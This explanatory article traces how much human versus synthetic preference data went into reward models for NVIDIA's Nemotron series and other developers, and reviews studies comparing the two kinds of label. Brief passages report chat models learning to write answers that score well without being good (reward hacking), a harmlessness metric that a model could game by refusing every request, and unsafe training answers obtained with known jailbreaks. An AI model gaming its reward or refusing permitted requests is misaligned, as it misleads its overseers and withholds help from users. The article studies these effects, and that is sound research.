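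The 13 companies in the 2025 index scored 40 out of 100 on average, down from 58 for the companies in the 2024 edition, and training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about. Some of the fall in scores may be due to new questions and new companies. More encouragingly, some developers will evidently answer a direct question about human labour, at least when they used none. When the Stanford researchers asked in 2024, several companies stated for the first time that they had used no human labour to create their training data.

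### A form that would make shares comparable

A developer could report the necessary figures in ten lines, without naming its vendors or disclosing what it paid them. If the number of labels is confidential, it could give percentages on most lines instead. The entries in the last column are invented.

| Line | What to enter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | A separate form for each reward model and for preference tuning | Preference tuning |
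| Total used | Preference pairs after filtering, each counted once | 500,000 |
| Person judged from scratch | Pairs | 40,000 |
| Person checked a model's label | Pairs | 10,000 |
| Model judged, nobody checked | Pairs, and the model's name and version | 400,000 |
| Automatic check or fixed rule decided | Pairs | 50,000 |
| Collected before filtering | Pairs, for each of the four methods | 80,000; 12,000; 430,000; 50,000 |
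| Judgments per pair | Average for people and for models | 3; 1 |
| Upstream human labels | Number behind the judging model, or "unknown" | 10,000 pairs |
| AI tools | What annotators could use, and how the developer checked | Web search only; timing and spot checks |

The human share in this example is 8 per cent if only judgments made from scratch count, and 10 per cent if human-checked labels count as well. Leaving automatic checks and fixed rules out of the total raises the first figure to 8.9 per cent. A reader could calculate the share using another developer's definition and then compare the two developers' shares.

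## Has the human share fallen since 2024?

NVIDIA is the easiest developer to follow over time because it names its preference datasets and gives the size of many of them. By late 2025 it was training reward models on at least four times as many human labels as in 2024, but it had also started mixing in synthetic ones. It is harder to tell whether the human share of all its post-training data fell, partly because that share was already tiny.

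The series starts with Nemotron-4 340B in 2024. People had judged every one of the roughly 10,000 pairs that trained its reward model.

### What Nemotron-Cascade's 82,000 pairs contained

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of NVIDIA reasoning models from December 2025. Their reward model learned from 82,000 preference pairs. Ten thousand came from HelpSteer2, the human dataset that NVIDIA had used for Nemotron-4. Others came from its successor, HelpSteer3, which covers general, scientific, programming and multilingual prompts. The team started with 40,000 HelpSteer3 pairs and kept 36,000 after removing those whose two answers were rated about equally good.

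The reward model's data included 46,000 human-labelled pairs, or 56 per cent of the total. Counting all 50,000 human-labelled pairs would give 61 per cent, but about 4,000 of them were ties and were left out of the reward model's data.

The team generated the remaining 36,000 or so. It describes one method, in which DeepSeek-V3 rewrote a prompt to be slightly off-topic and a stronger version of the same model answered the altered prompt. That answer was labeled as rejected, and the weaker version's answer was labeled as chosen. For the blue-sky prompt, the stronger model might be asked to explain to a child why sunsets are red. Its answer could be excellent and still be wrong for the original question. As with Olmo 3's size rule, a rule determined the label, but here the stronger model wrote the worse answer.

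The team checked the quality of the rewritten prompts by hand and with an LLM judge. It may also have used other methods to make pairs, and it gives no count for any of them. The 56 per cent figure is therefore right only if none of the remaining pairs came from human comparisons, which seems likely.

Wang and colleagues nonetheless write that they trained the reward model on "pairwise human preference data", which, taken literally, would mean a human share of 100 per cent.

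The team tried starting this reward model from a model that had already learned from about 15 million preference examples, but the extra data did not improve the final result. That version led early in training, but an ordinary model of the same size caught up and finished slightly higher on RewardBench, at 95.2 against 94.1. This is only one comparison, on a test the team considers an imperfect guide, but it may help explain why NVIDIA's label counts are so much smaller than the 1.4 million comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2.

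### Public votes and synthetic refusals

For another model in the same month, NVIDIA instead used a generative reward model, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). The reward model compares two answers and predicts a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 for each, along with a ranking from 1 (the first answer is far better) to 6 (the second is far better).

The training data came from HelpSteer3, a synthetic safety set, and a commercially usable part of a public dataset of Arena votes. NVIDIA doesn't give the size of the last two. Judging by its name, "arena-human-preference-140k", the full Arena dataset has about 140,000 votes. If NVIDIA used all of HelpSteer3, the reward model learned from between about 40,000 and 180,000 human labels.

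Even these labels may not come entirely from people. Arena visitors choose between two answers rather than scoring each one from 1 to 5. NVIDIA doesn't explain how it turned the votes into the three numbers, and a model could have filled in the missing scores.

The safety set needed no human comparisons. NVIDIA paired a safe answer with an unsafe one for each harmful request, and a helpful answer with an unnecessary refusal for each harmless request. It obtained the unsafe answers with known jailbreaks or by using an automatic classifier to find harmful outputs. Five open models generated the answers, and NVIDIA picked one pair per prompt at random.

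The human share of this reward model's data depends on the size of the safety set, which was probably small. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports taking only 4,000 safety examples from Nemotron 3 Nano's supervised fine-tuning data, and NVIDIA built the safety pairs from the same prompt collections. If there were also about 4,000 safety pairs, people would have labelled more than 90 per cent of the reward model's data, a much higher share than in Nemotron-Cascade, which appeared in the same month.

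NVIDIA used the labels as an answer key. The reward model made its predictions and earned a reward according to how close they were:

reward = −|error in the first score| − |error in the second score| − |error in the ranking| − 10 if the output broke the required format

Suppose the human label is 4 for the simple explanation of the blue sky, 2 for the optics lecture, and 2 for the ranking of the pair. A prediction of 5, 2 and 1 is off by one on the first score and by one on the ranking, so its reward is −2. The reward model attempted each pair eight times per batch, and NVIDIA also included every pair with the answers swapped. NVIDIA could therefore use one human label to grade at least sixteen attempts.

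### 2,048 comparisons per step

The finished reward model then compared answers that no person had seen. At each step of this stage, Nemotron 3 Nano generated 16 new answers to each of 128 prompts. Comparing every pair of answers would have taken 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 comparisons per prompt. To save computing time, NVIDIA arranged the answers in a ring and had the reward model compare each one only with the next. This took 16 comparisons per prompt, with each answer appearing once as the first in a pair and once as the second.

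128 × 16 = 2,048 comparisons per step

After 20 steps, the reward model had made more comparisons than there are pairs in HelpSteer3. NVIDIA kept three people's judgments for each pair, about 120,000 in all. The reward model would pass that number in 59 steps, and even 180,000 comparisons would take it only 88 steps.

Yang and colleagues used the same preference data for Nemotron-Cascade 2 but had the reward model make all 120 comparisons per prompt. The table compares the three models.

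| Model | Judgments per prompt | Judgments per step | Steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade | 8 scores | 1,024 | About 800 | About 819,000 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 16 comparisons | 2,048 | Not stated | Unknown |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 120 comparisons | 15,360 | About 30 | About 461,000 |

The totals use different units. Nemotron-Cascade's reward model scored one answer at a time, but scores for eight answers are enough to rank all 28 possible pairs of them, so its total could also be given as 2.9 million ranked pairs. The table therefore can't show whether NVIDIA came to rely more on machine judgments.

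These judgments did not take work away from annotators either. At Lambert's minimum of about a dollar per label, human comparisons for Nemotron-Cascade 2 would have cost about $461,000, and training would have had to pause at every step while people judged 15,360 pairs. OpenAI already used a reward model for this part of the work on InstructGPT in 2022. If the human share included such judgments, it would have been low from the beginning of RLHF.

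### Stronger models and weaker reward models

A chat model can learn to write answers that score well but aren't good. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the report on a much larger model released in June, NVIDIA writes that larger and more capable models do this more often, particularly when the reward model is smaller or less capable. Using reward models that reason before scoring helps, but NVIDIA still found "substantial failure cases", so it built a new reward model on Ultra itself and enlarged the training data.

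If stronger chat models keep exposing faults in reward models, developers may need more human labels, or harder ones, to correct those faults. But NVIDIA doesn't say how much data it added for Ultra or who labelled it, so the new data could equally be synthetic.

Developers can also improve a reward model without buying labels. Wang and colleagues trained reward models of four sizes, and RewardBench scores rose from 92.0 for the smallest to 95.2 for the largest. The small models gave more weight to an answer's style than to its overall quality. Ultra's reward model can also follow written principles, so NVIDIA could change what it rewarded between rounds of training without retraining the reward model.

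Human preferences reached Ultra by a longer route than they had reached Nemotron-4. NVIDIA used the reward model to train a separate "chat teacher", one of more than ten specialised versions of Ultra. The main model then wrote answers of its own, and the relevant teacher assessed every token in them:

signal for a token = log(probability under the teacher) − log(probability under the student)

If the teacher gives a word a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the signal is about 0.69, and training makes the word more likely. This stage adds no preference labels because the teacher does not rank pairs of answers.

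Yang and colleagues tested this method on Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult chat prompts. After 52 steps, their model scored 85.5 on the hard prompts and 71.0 on creative writing. Ordinary training with the reward model took 160 steps to reach 80.7 and 71.2. The comparison excludes the training of the teacher, which had learned from the reward model. Still, the method lets developers reuse the effect of existing human labels without new scores from a reward model.

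The newest models in the series were trained differently. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a full set of stages for Super, including RLHF and an alignment teacher. Lightning, the smaller model, had only supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. Preferences still entered Lightning's training indirectly, because a generative reward model had selected the answers in two of its chat datasets.

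### Three trends in one series

The table shows how many human preference labels NVIDIA used, their share of the reward model's data, and their share of all supervised and preference data. It excludes reinforcement learning tasks.

| Model | Human preference labels | Share of reward-model data | Share of supervised and preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B, 2024 | 10,000 | 100% | 0.7% |
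| Nemotron-Cascade, December 2025 | 46,000 | About 56% | About 0.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, December 2025 | 40,000–180,000 | Unknown, perhaps over 90% | 0.2–1.0% |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2, 2026 | Same data as Nano | Unknown, perhaps over 90% | 0.1–0.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, June 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The number of human labels rose between 2024 and the end of 2025. NVIDIA's own datasets grew from about 10,000 pairs to 50,000, and Nano added public votes. The reports on Cascade 2 and Ultra don't show whether the rise continued.

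The human share of reward-model data fell from 100 per cent, since the data for both reward models from December 2025 included some synthetic pairs. The share was probably much lower for Nemotron-Cascade than for Nano, so there is no steady decline to extrapolate into 2026.

The human share of all supervised and preference data is the least certain. The Nemotron-Cascade figure comes from adding up its supervised datasets, which contain about 12.7 million examples if each example is counted once. For Nano, NVIDIA reports more than 18 million. NVIDIA trained on some small datasets many times, so this total may include repeats, which would make the human share look too low. Nano's range includes the 2024 share of 0.7 per cent, so it is unclear whether the share has risen or fallen.

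Cascade 2 shows how this share can fall without any change in human work. Yang and colleagues kept Nano's preference data but used about 27 million supervised examples, nearly all with model-written answers. The larger supervised set alone would cut the human share by about a third.

The Ultra report lists 224,000 supervised training samples, each a bundle of many conversations, up to 294,912 tokens long in the first stage and longer in the second. This count can't be compared directly with Nano's 18 million samples. If Ultra's reward model had used only HelpSteer3's 40,000 labels, counting each bundle as one example would give a human share of about 15 per cent, but that figure would be meaningless because it mixes single labels with bundles of conversations.

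People also contributed in ways these columns don't show. Where the annotations were good, Wang and colleagues kept some of the original answers in their supervised data. Ultra's training included tasks built with outside data vendors. NVIDIA gives too little detail in the later reports to update the 98 per cent figure for Nemotron-4.

### How automatic checks lower the share

Tasks with verifiable rewards add training examples but no preference labels, so they lower the human share of the total even when people do as much work as before. NVIDIA lists about 350,000 such tasks for Nano's reinforcement learning, including 121,000 mathematics problems, 135,000 multiple-choice questions and 22,000 programming problems. If a developer with 40,000 human-labelled pairs added 350,000 such tasks, the human share would fall from 100 per cent to about 10 per cent.

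These tasks were mostly an addition to NVIDIA's training. The company describes Nano as its first effort to scale up reinforcement learning in post-training. Not all the rewards were automatic checks in the strict sense. For about 15,000 of the tasks, which involved long documents and subtle instructions, an LLM judge decided whether the answer was good enough.

Automatic checks can also produce many preference pairs from a small set of problems. In an experiment for Nano, NVIDIA took 2,000 mathematics and science problems, had the model write 32 solutions to each, and made about 50,000 preference pairs. The labels depended on whether the answer was correct and, in some cases, whether the model had tried to use a tool it didn't have. NVIDIA did not use these pairs for the released model, and found that 10,000 or fewer worked about as well. If it had kept them all, they would have outnumbered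 the pairs in HelpSteer3, and NVIDIA's human share would have fallen sharply.

Automatic checks did replace some training that human labels might have guided. Wang and colleagues left mathematics and competitive programming prompts out of their RLHF stage because the reward model was less reliable on them than a program. Including mathematics had lowered the model's score on a competition test by 2 per cent. HelpSteer3 contains human judgments on scientific and programming questions, and these could still train the reward model, but the chat model learned these skills mostly from other rewards.

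Developers can also change how much a reward model contributes without changing its labels. A program can check that a summary has fewer than 300 words but cannot judge its quality. For one type of model, Wang and colleagues therefore added the reward model's score whenever an answer passed the check. Yang and colleagues dropped the reward model from this stage and relied on later RLHF to repair any loss of quality.

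RLHF with a reward model trained partly on human labels had a surprisingly large effect on programming, even though this stage contained no competitive programming prompts. The 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-Cascade model that can answer with or without long reasoning scored 56.7 on a programming benchmark after supervised fine-tuning, 67.2 after RLHF, and 71.1 after all the later stages with verifiable rewards. Wang and colleagues credit RLHF with making the model less wordy and repetitive, which left more room to finish its reasoning within the length limit. Some of the later gain might have come without RLHF, but the human labels had a larger effect than their share of about 0.4 per cent of the data suggests.

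### A second developer

Skywork AI published figures for its reward models in both 2024 and 2025. The number of human labels rose from about 14,000 to an estimated 78,000 or more, but their share of the pairs fell from 17 per cent to probably less than half a per cent.

Skywork's human share fell while its number of human labels rose, as happened at NVIDIA between Nemotron-4 and Nemotron-Cascade. Skywork's share fell much more steeply because it used its human labels to sort millions of existing pairs. The comparison is not quite fair because most or all of the earlier human labels were converted ratings or safety labels, while the later ones were direct judgments. The two percentages do not show this improvement or the increase in number.

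The Allen Institute for AI did not rely on new human comparisons for the preference data it published for Tülu 3 in 2024 or Olmo 3 in 2025, so its human share could not fall. The LLM judge's role did change, and the size rule replaced the judge entirely in the reasoning version of Olmo 3.

### What this says about other companies

These three developers are a poor sample of the field, because companies that keep their data private may still buy far more human comparisons.

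Apple described its post-training in both 2024 and 2025 but gave no count of human labels in either year, so its human share could have risen or fallen. Google repeated a sentence about "human-preference data," which doesn't show whether its share changed either.

The apparent trend also depends on the starting year. In 2022, people made about 43 per cent of the judgments in the mixture that Anthropic used for Constitutional AI. In 2025, the human share for Nemotron-Cascade's reward model was about 56 per cent. Comparing only these two projects would suggest that the human share had risen.

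## What happens when human labels are replaced?

A low human share is a problem only if synthetic labels produce worse models. Several groups have tested this by training similar models, some on human labels and others on synthetic ones. Their results differ, partly because some groups asked people to score the finished models, while others used a language model or previously collected human votes.

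### The same number of labels

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes an early comparison at Google of human and AI labels on the same pairs of answers. The pairs came from older OpenAI and Anthropic datasets and already had human labels. Google's PaLM 2 Large labelled them again, giving the probability that each answer was better. The researchers showed the model each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a small chat model.

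People compared each trained model with a version that had only had supervised fine-tuning. They preferred the model trained on synthetic labels 71 per cent of the time for summaries and 63 per cent for helpful conversation, and the model trained on human labels 73 and 64 per cent of the time. When people compared the two trained models directly, they chose the synthetic-label model 50 per cent of the time for summaries and 52 per cent for conversation, which is no clear difference.

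The model trained on synthetic labels did better on harmlessness than the one trained on human labels. Raters judged 88 per cent of its answers harmless, against 76 per cent with human labels and 64 per cent before preference tuning. But the raters marked each answer only as harmless or harmful, so a model could have scored well by refusing every request.

PaLM 2 had agreed with the human labels on only about 72 per cent of the sampled harmlessness pairs. Agreement with old human labels is therefore a poor guide to how well new labels will work. On summaries, the model agreed with people 78 per cent of the time, slightly above the estimated 73 to 77 per cent agreement between two people. That comparison favours the model because Lee and colleagues counted only pairs on which the annotators had been confident.

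Labels from a weak judge could still be useful. The smallest PaLM 2 model's labels matched human labels on 63 per cent of the summary pairs, yet people preferred a chat model trained on its labels to the fine-tuned version 68 per cent of the time. Combining human and synthetic labels was no better than using human labels alone.

The researchers estimated that synthetic labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. The experiment used the same number of each, so it couldn't show what a developer might achieve by spending the savings on more labels.

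### The same amount of money

In November 2026, Banerjee and colleagues used their price estimates to compare the results of training on each kind of data with the same budget. They trained three open base models, Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on two tasks: helpful conversation and summarising Reddit posts. They first trained each model to imitate the chosen answers, then applied direct preference optimisation using the pairs.

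The budgets were $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000, plus $13,000 for human data only. The table shows roughly what some of these budgets buy.

| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic conversation pairs | Synthetic summary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,000 | 21,000 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 52,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

For each of 2,048 test prompts, an LLM judge, gpt-oss-20b, compared each trained model's answer with the one people had preferred in the original datasets. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge picked the trained model's answer.

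At every budget tested with both kinds of data, synthetic data matched or beat all the human datasets. Most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars. After that, the helpfulness win rate levelled off for Llama and Qwen, and for Olmo it fell from 87.6 to 79.4 per cent at the $1,000 level. Olmo also stopped mid-sentence in 17.5 per cent of its answers, up from 5.5 per cent. One small model wrote all the synthetic conversations and one judge labelled them, so the models probably learned little new from the later examples.

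HelpSteer3, the best of the human datasets for helpfulness, barely improved the models at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, it beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. Human data can produce a better chat model than synthetic data, but in this experiment it cost more than ten times as much as the largest synthetic dataset.

On summaries, models trained on human data never matched the win rates of those trained on synthetic data. Llama reached 59 per cent with $13,000 of human data and 72 per cent with synthetic data. Qwen's win rate fell from 41 per cent before training to 20 per cent with 230 human pairs, and it needed about 6,000 pairs, costing $7,800, to recover. Even with 12,000 pairs it reached 53 per cent, still below its synthetic result.

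The human datasets also differed widely in quality. All three models performed worse after training on one of them, Stanford Human Preferences, than before, and filtering it by topic and score didn't solve the problem. Its labels come from Reddit scores. A comment counts as preferred if it outscored an earlier comment on the same post. Nobody was asked which comment was more helpful, but a developer could still count these as human labels.

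Banerjee and colleagues also spent $13,000 on mixtures, with 95 to 99 per cent of the money going to human data. A 95 per cent share buys about 9,500 human pairs, and the remaining 5 per cent buys about 64,000 synthetic conversation pairs. The mixtures mostly did worse than the better single source, and some did worse than both. With mixtures, Llama's win rate on summaries was between 52 and 56 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for synthetic data alone, which cost $1,000 or less. The researchers suggest that mixing diluted whichever source was better. They divided the budget between the two kinds of data without choosing which pairs people should label, so the result is stronger evidence against simple pooling than against combining the two in general.

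### Was it the labels, the answers or the judge?

The budget experiment is useful for deciding which dataset to buy, but it is weaker evidence about whether humans or AI make better judgments. The datasets differ in their prompts and answers as well as their labels. A base model also has to learn to behave like an assistant, and 98,000 example answers probably teach this better than 769, whoever ranked them. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same pairs for human and AI labels.

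The synthetic conversations may also have had an advantage because the researchers modelled them on the Anthropic dataset that supplied the test prompts. But Anthropic's human data did worse than HelpSteer3, so a similar format can't be the whole explanation.

The judge may also have favoured models trained on synthetic labels. Qwen3 32B made those labels and gpt-oss-20b scored the results. The two models could share biases that people don't have, such as towards a particular style of answer. A chat model trained on Qwen's labels would learn to write answers that fit those biases, and gpt-oss-20b would score them higher. Some of the win rate would then measure agreement between the two models rather than human preference.

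Models trained on synthetic conversations gave answers averaging 82 tokens, compared with 288 for those trained on HelpSteer3, so the helpfulness result probably isn't explained by LLM judges often favouring long answers. On summaries, the judge's instructions may have mattered more. The judge had to put conciseness and clean formatting ahead of coverage, and ignore whether a summary sounded human. These rules probably helped the models trained on synthetic data, whose summaries averaged 92 tokens, compared with 213 for those trained on human data. The rules are not unreasonable, since a summary should be short.

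Two of the paper's authors checked the judge by labelling 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with one author 72 per cent of the time and with the other 76 per cent, and the two authors agreed with each other 80 per cent of the time. On summaries, the corresponding figures were 78, 66 and 60 per cent. With so few comparisons, each figure could easily be off by more than ten points. The paper also doesn't report agreement separately for models trained on human and synthetic data, which would show any bias towards one of them.

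Uncertainty about the price of human labels is less of a concern, because the pattern held at every price the researchers tried, and expert annotators would cost more.

### 155,577 votes, labelled again

In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (October 2026) used human votes, rather than an LLM judge, as the test. They took 155,577 votes that Arena visitors had cast between two chatbot answers and had Gemini 3 Flash label the same pairs. Its choice matched the visitor's 68 per cent of the time.

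The researchers then trained small reward models on 45,000 human votes, on 110,000 Gemini labels for other pairs, or on both. They tested the models on 547 other Arena votes, all on specialised prompts. The models trained only on human votes predicted the test votes best, and those trained only on Gemini labels did poorly. Those trained on both came in between, so adding the Gemini labels to the human votes made predictions worse.

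The result changed when the researchers gave each training example its own weight:

total loss = w₁ × loss₁ + w₂ × loss₂ + … + wₙ × lossₙ

The researchers gave every training example a weight of 1 and trained a reward model. They then calculated how a small change in each weight would have affected the model's predictions of 3,000 separate expert-prompt votes. They raised the weights of examples that improved the predictions, lowered the others, and repeated the process. With these weights, the Gemini labels did almost as well as the human votes, and a mixture of the two did better than either. Even the version trained only on Gemini's labels relied on human votes, because the 3,000 votes determined how much each label counted.

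Simple pooling failed here, as it had for Banerjee and colleagues, although one group was training reward models and the other chat models. The Arena result suggests that synthetic labels can usefully supplement human ones if a developer has a good way to decide which labels to trust.

This test favours human labels because the reward models had to predict votes by Arena visitors, and the human training data consisted of votes by other Arena visitors. An LLM judge may favour synthetic labels in a similar way. A different test used science, mathematics and programming answers that qualified annotators had compared or that had a known correct solution. On that test, training on all 155,577 votes gave an average loss of 0.663, barely better than the 0.693 from always guessing 50 per cent. Learned weights reduced the loss to 0.557.

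Human votes can also be harmful. When Driss and colleagues added 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or saboteurs, the reward model's predictions got worse, especially when there were few genuine votes. The weights corrected this in almost every case.

### When a judge and a voter disagree

The 68 per cent figure does not mean that Gemini was wrong about the other 32 per cent. Each comparison was with one visitor's choice. Suppose 70 out of 100 visitors would prefer the simple explanation of the blue sky and 30 would prefer the optics lecture. A judge that always picked the simple one would match a random visitor 70 per cent of the time, although it had correctly identified the majority's preference. Two random visitors would agree with each other even less often:

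0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

Gemini might therefore have picked the majority's choice on nearly every pair, or it might have made clear mistakes on a third of them. One vote per pair isn't enough to tell which, but several votes on each pair could be.

Divided opinion can also make synthetic labels look worse than they are. Driss and colleagues measured loss, which penalises overconfidence as well as wrong choices. In the blue-sky example, a reward model that gives the simple answer a 70 per cent chance of winning has an average loss of 0.61. A reward model trained on labels from a judge that always picks the same answer might give it 95 per cent, for an average loss of 0.93, which is worse than guessing even though both models rank the answers the same way. This may explain some of the gap between human votes and Gemini labels.

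The difference between human and AI labels may not matter much if a developer only needs to know which answer to reward, but it matters more if the developer wants the model to recognise that people disagree. A single verdict from an AI judge leaves out that information, although Lee and colleagues kept some of it by training on PaLM 2's probabilities.

### Asking people for their reasons

People can give a reason for their choice, which is especially useful for training generative reward models. With only two options to choose from, these models can easily write a flawed critique and still pick the right answer.

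*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' critiques with those written by HelpSteer3's annotators. When Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the same answer as the annotators, its critique failed to match their main reasons in 26 per cent of cases. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figure was 34 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged whether the critiques matched, and it agreed with the researchers' own verdicts on 45 of 49 test cases.

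Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used human critiques to train generative reward models. They had 60,000 preference pairs, of which 12,000 came with critiques from HelpSteer3's annotators. A helper model learned from these critiques to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. Another helper checked the reward model's critique against the list and counted the points it got right (m), left out (u) or got wrong (e):

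critique score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique with three points right, one missing and one wrong would score 6/9, or about 0.67. The reward model received a reward of 1 for picking the labelled winner, plus a bonus based on this score. It received no bonus for a wrong pick, however good the critique. The helpers could also score critiques of the other 48,000 pairs, which had no human-written critiques.

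Compared with training on the same 60,000 labels alone, the method raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 65.9 to 69.2 per cent for a reward model based on Qwen3 4B, and from 67.4 to 70.3 per cent for one based on Gemma 3 12B. The improvement might have come from parts of the method other than the human critiques, so Li and colleagues also ran it with 0, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 critiques while keeping all 60,000 labels. Accuracy increased with the number of critiques, which is better evidence that the human contribution mattered. Qwen3.7-Max had first turned the critiques into lists of points, so the contribution was not purely human.

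The critiques were useful mainly because the helpers could apply what they had learned to other pairs. When the researchers used the bonus and related guidance only on the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, the Gemma reward model averaged 67.4 per cent, the same as with no critiques. Wang and colleagues similarly found with their own method that rewarding good critiques on only part of the data was worse than not rewarding them at all, perhaps because the reward model received conflicting signals.

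### Sending people only the doubtful cases

Developers can also save human effort by choosing which pairs people see. Skywork did this when it looked for more pairs like those its reward model got wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested a related method at Microsoft that starts with no human labels. GPT-4o labelled every pair, and the researchers trained a reward model on its choices. They then calculated a margin for each pair:

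margin = r(answer GPT-4o chose) − r(answer GPT-4o rejected)

A large positive margin means the label fits the pattern the reward model has learned, so it is probably right. A small or negative margin suggests the pair is difficult or GPT-4o mislabeled it. The researchers automatically reversed the labels with the most negative margins and used human labels for the next most doubtful pairs. They trained a new reward model on these human labels and the GPT-4o labels most likely to be right, then repeated the process.

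On Anthropic's conversations, the reward model reached 89.6 per cent accuracy with human labels for 6 per cent of the data, compared with 74.7 per cent for GPT-4o. On Reddit summaries, it reached 88.0 per cent with human labels for 7 per cent of the data, compared with 78.8 per cent for GPT-4o. Each targeted human label improved accuracy 15.9 times as much as a randomly placed one on the conversations, and 5.3 times as much on the summaries.

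Xu and colleagues also used the labels to train chat models. The table gives the percentage of these models' answers that an LLM judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, preferred to those of a model with only supervised fine-tuning.

| Labels | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for 6–7% of pairs chosen at random | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for 6–7% of pairs chosen by margin | 58.1 | 62.3 |
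| Human only | 55.7 | 60.2 |

The targeted mixture even beat fully human labels, which the researchers attribute to removing noisy labels. An LLM judge scored this test too, and the differences on summaries are small.

In a separate test on the conversations, choosing the right pairs for human labelling made almost no difference until the researchers also changed how they used the labels. Accuracy was 75.7 per cent after five rounds without any human labels, and 75.8 per cent with targeted human labels added in the ordinary way. It reached 87.7 per cent when the researchers repeated each human label four times in the training data and left out more of the doubtful GPT-4o labels.

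Other developers may need more than 6 or 7 per cent. The human labels in this test came from existing datasets, not from annotators who had to work through many hard cases. The labels were also probably more consistent than usual, because accuracy near 90 per cent is surprisingly high for this kind of data. Anthropic reported agreement of only about 63 per cent for its helpfulness comparisons, and no reward model could predict such inconsistent labels with accuracy near 90 per cent.

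Like other methods that show people only doubtful labels, this one can miss a consistent bias in GPT-4o's choices, because the reward model would learn the same bias and give the biased labels large positive margins. Xu and colleagues have people check a few high-margin pairs before training, which could reveal a serious mismatch, but this check uses less than 0.1 per cent of the data. A larger random sample would be more likely to detect a consistent bias, but it would cost more.

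### Where human labels still help

Buying human labels in bulk is hard to justify when the comparisons are ordinary and the budget is small. Human labels are more valuable when a model judge is likely to be wrong or lacks information about what the developer wants, as when a company has its own rules for a good answer. Developers can also use a few thousand human labels to check which synthetic labels to trust, provided the human labels come from the people or experts whose judgment the developer wants to follow.

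Lee and colleagues recommend using trained human experts in sensitive fields such as medicine, law and employment, where an AI judge's biases could do serious harm. The advice is sensible, but none of these experiments tested it.

The judges in these studies, from PaLM 2 to Gemini 3 Flash, were also weaker than the best models of late 2026. Better judges should make fewer mistakes about facts and code, so developers will probably need fewer human labels to correct those mistakes. But on questions of taste, developers still have to ask some people what they prefer to check a judge's predictions.

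## What work is left for human raters?

Even if synthetic labels train a chat model as well as human labels do, a developer may still have reasons to use human raters, depending on what it wants from them. Developers seldom explain this in their technical reports. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators can have.

On the extension view, annotators stand in for the developer's staff, who know what they want but don't have time to judge every answer. On the evidence view, annotators know something the staff do not, such as whether a medical dose is correct or whether a community would find a joke offensive. On the authority view, annotators decide on behalf of the public, and the developer has a reason to follow their decision even if it thinks they are wrong.

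The raters' role affects whom a developer should hire and how it should check their work. When OpenAI hired annotators for InstructGPT, it used 75 per cent agreement with its researchers as a soft cut-off, and the researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences". This cut-off is sensible for extension, but it would ruin a survey of public opinion because it removes people for disagreeing with the researchers.

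Coyne argues that many instructions leave annotators unsure what their role is. OpenAI asked its annotators to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but an annotator could wonder whether to judge this by company policy, community standards or a personal view. This uncertainty may partly explain why annotators often disagree.

### Can a good predictor stand in for people?

On the extension view, a model can replace the annotators. The staff could always overrule their annotators, so they lose nothing by switching to a model that predicts their choices more accurately than the annotators do. The staff still have to judge enough examples to show what they want, and judge more when they change their minds.

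If annotators supply evidence about a fact, accuracy is what counts, and a model that knows the correct dose more often than they do is a better witness. But people may make different mistakes from one another, while copies of one model tend to make the same ones. Suppose three annotators are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent. The chance that the majority is right is

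0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If three copies of a judge are each right 75 per cent of the time and wrong on the same questions, together they are still right only 75 per cent of the time. The small panel beats a single judge that is better than any of the panel's members.

Evidence about opinion works more like a poll. If 70 of 100 people would prefer the simple explanation of the blue sky, a developer can learn this from a model that predicts 70 per cent. But opinions change, and the developer can check whether the prediction is still right only by asking people again. The prediction is probably least reliable for groups who wrote little of the model's training text and few of its labels.

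On the authority view, accuracy isn't enough. A forecast that correctly predicts every seat in an election does not elect anyone.

### Should people decide even when a model could predict them?

The best argument for keeping human raters is that a decision's authority depends partly on who makes it. One of Coyne's examples is whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but whether to refuse is a question of democratic legitimacy, and Coyne thinks the public should have a binding say in it. A model that predicts the public's votes cannot give the developer the public's permission. The people it imitates never got to hear the other side and change their minds. The model also belongs to the developer, who could retrain it whenever they disliked the results.

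The case for replacing human annotators starts from how little authority they have now, since developers choose, pay and overrule them. Coyne accepts that a lone annotator has no special authority, and that a group would have to be random or representative to have any. The developer would probably also have to agree to be bound by the group's decisions. Few projects come close to meeting these conditions. A model trained on answers from a proper sample of the public might represent more people than 40 contractors do. No human panel could make the 15,360 comparisons that Nemotron-Cascade 2 needed at each training step.

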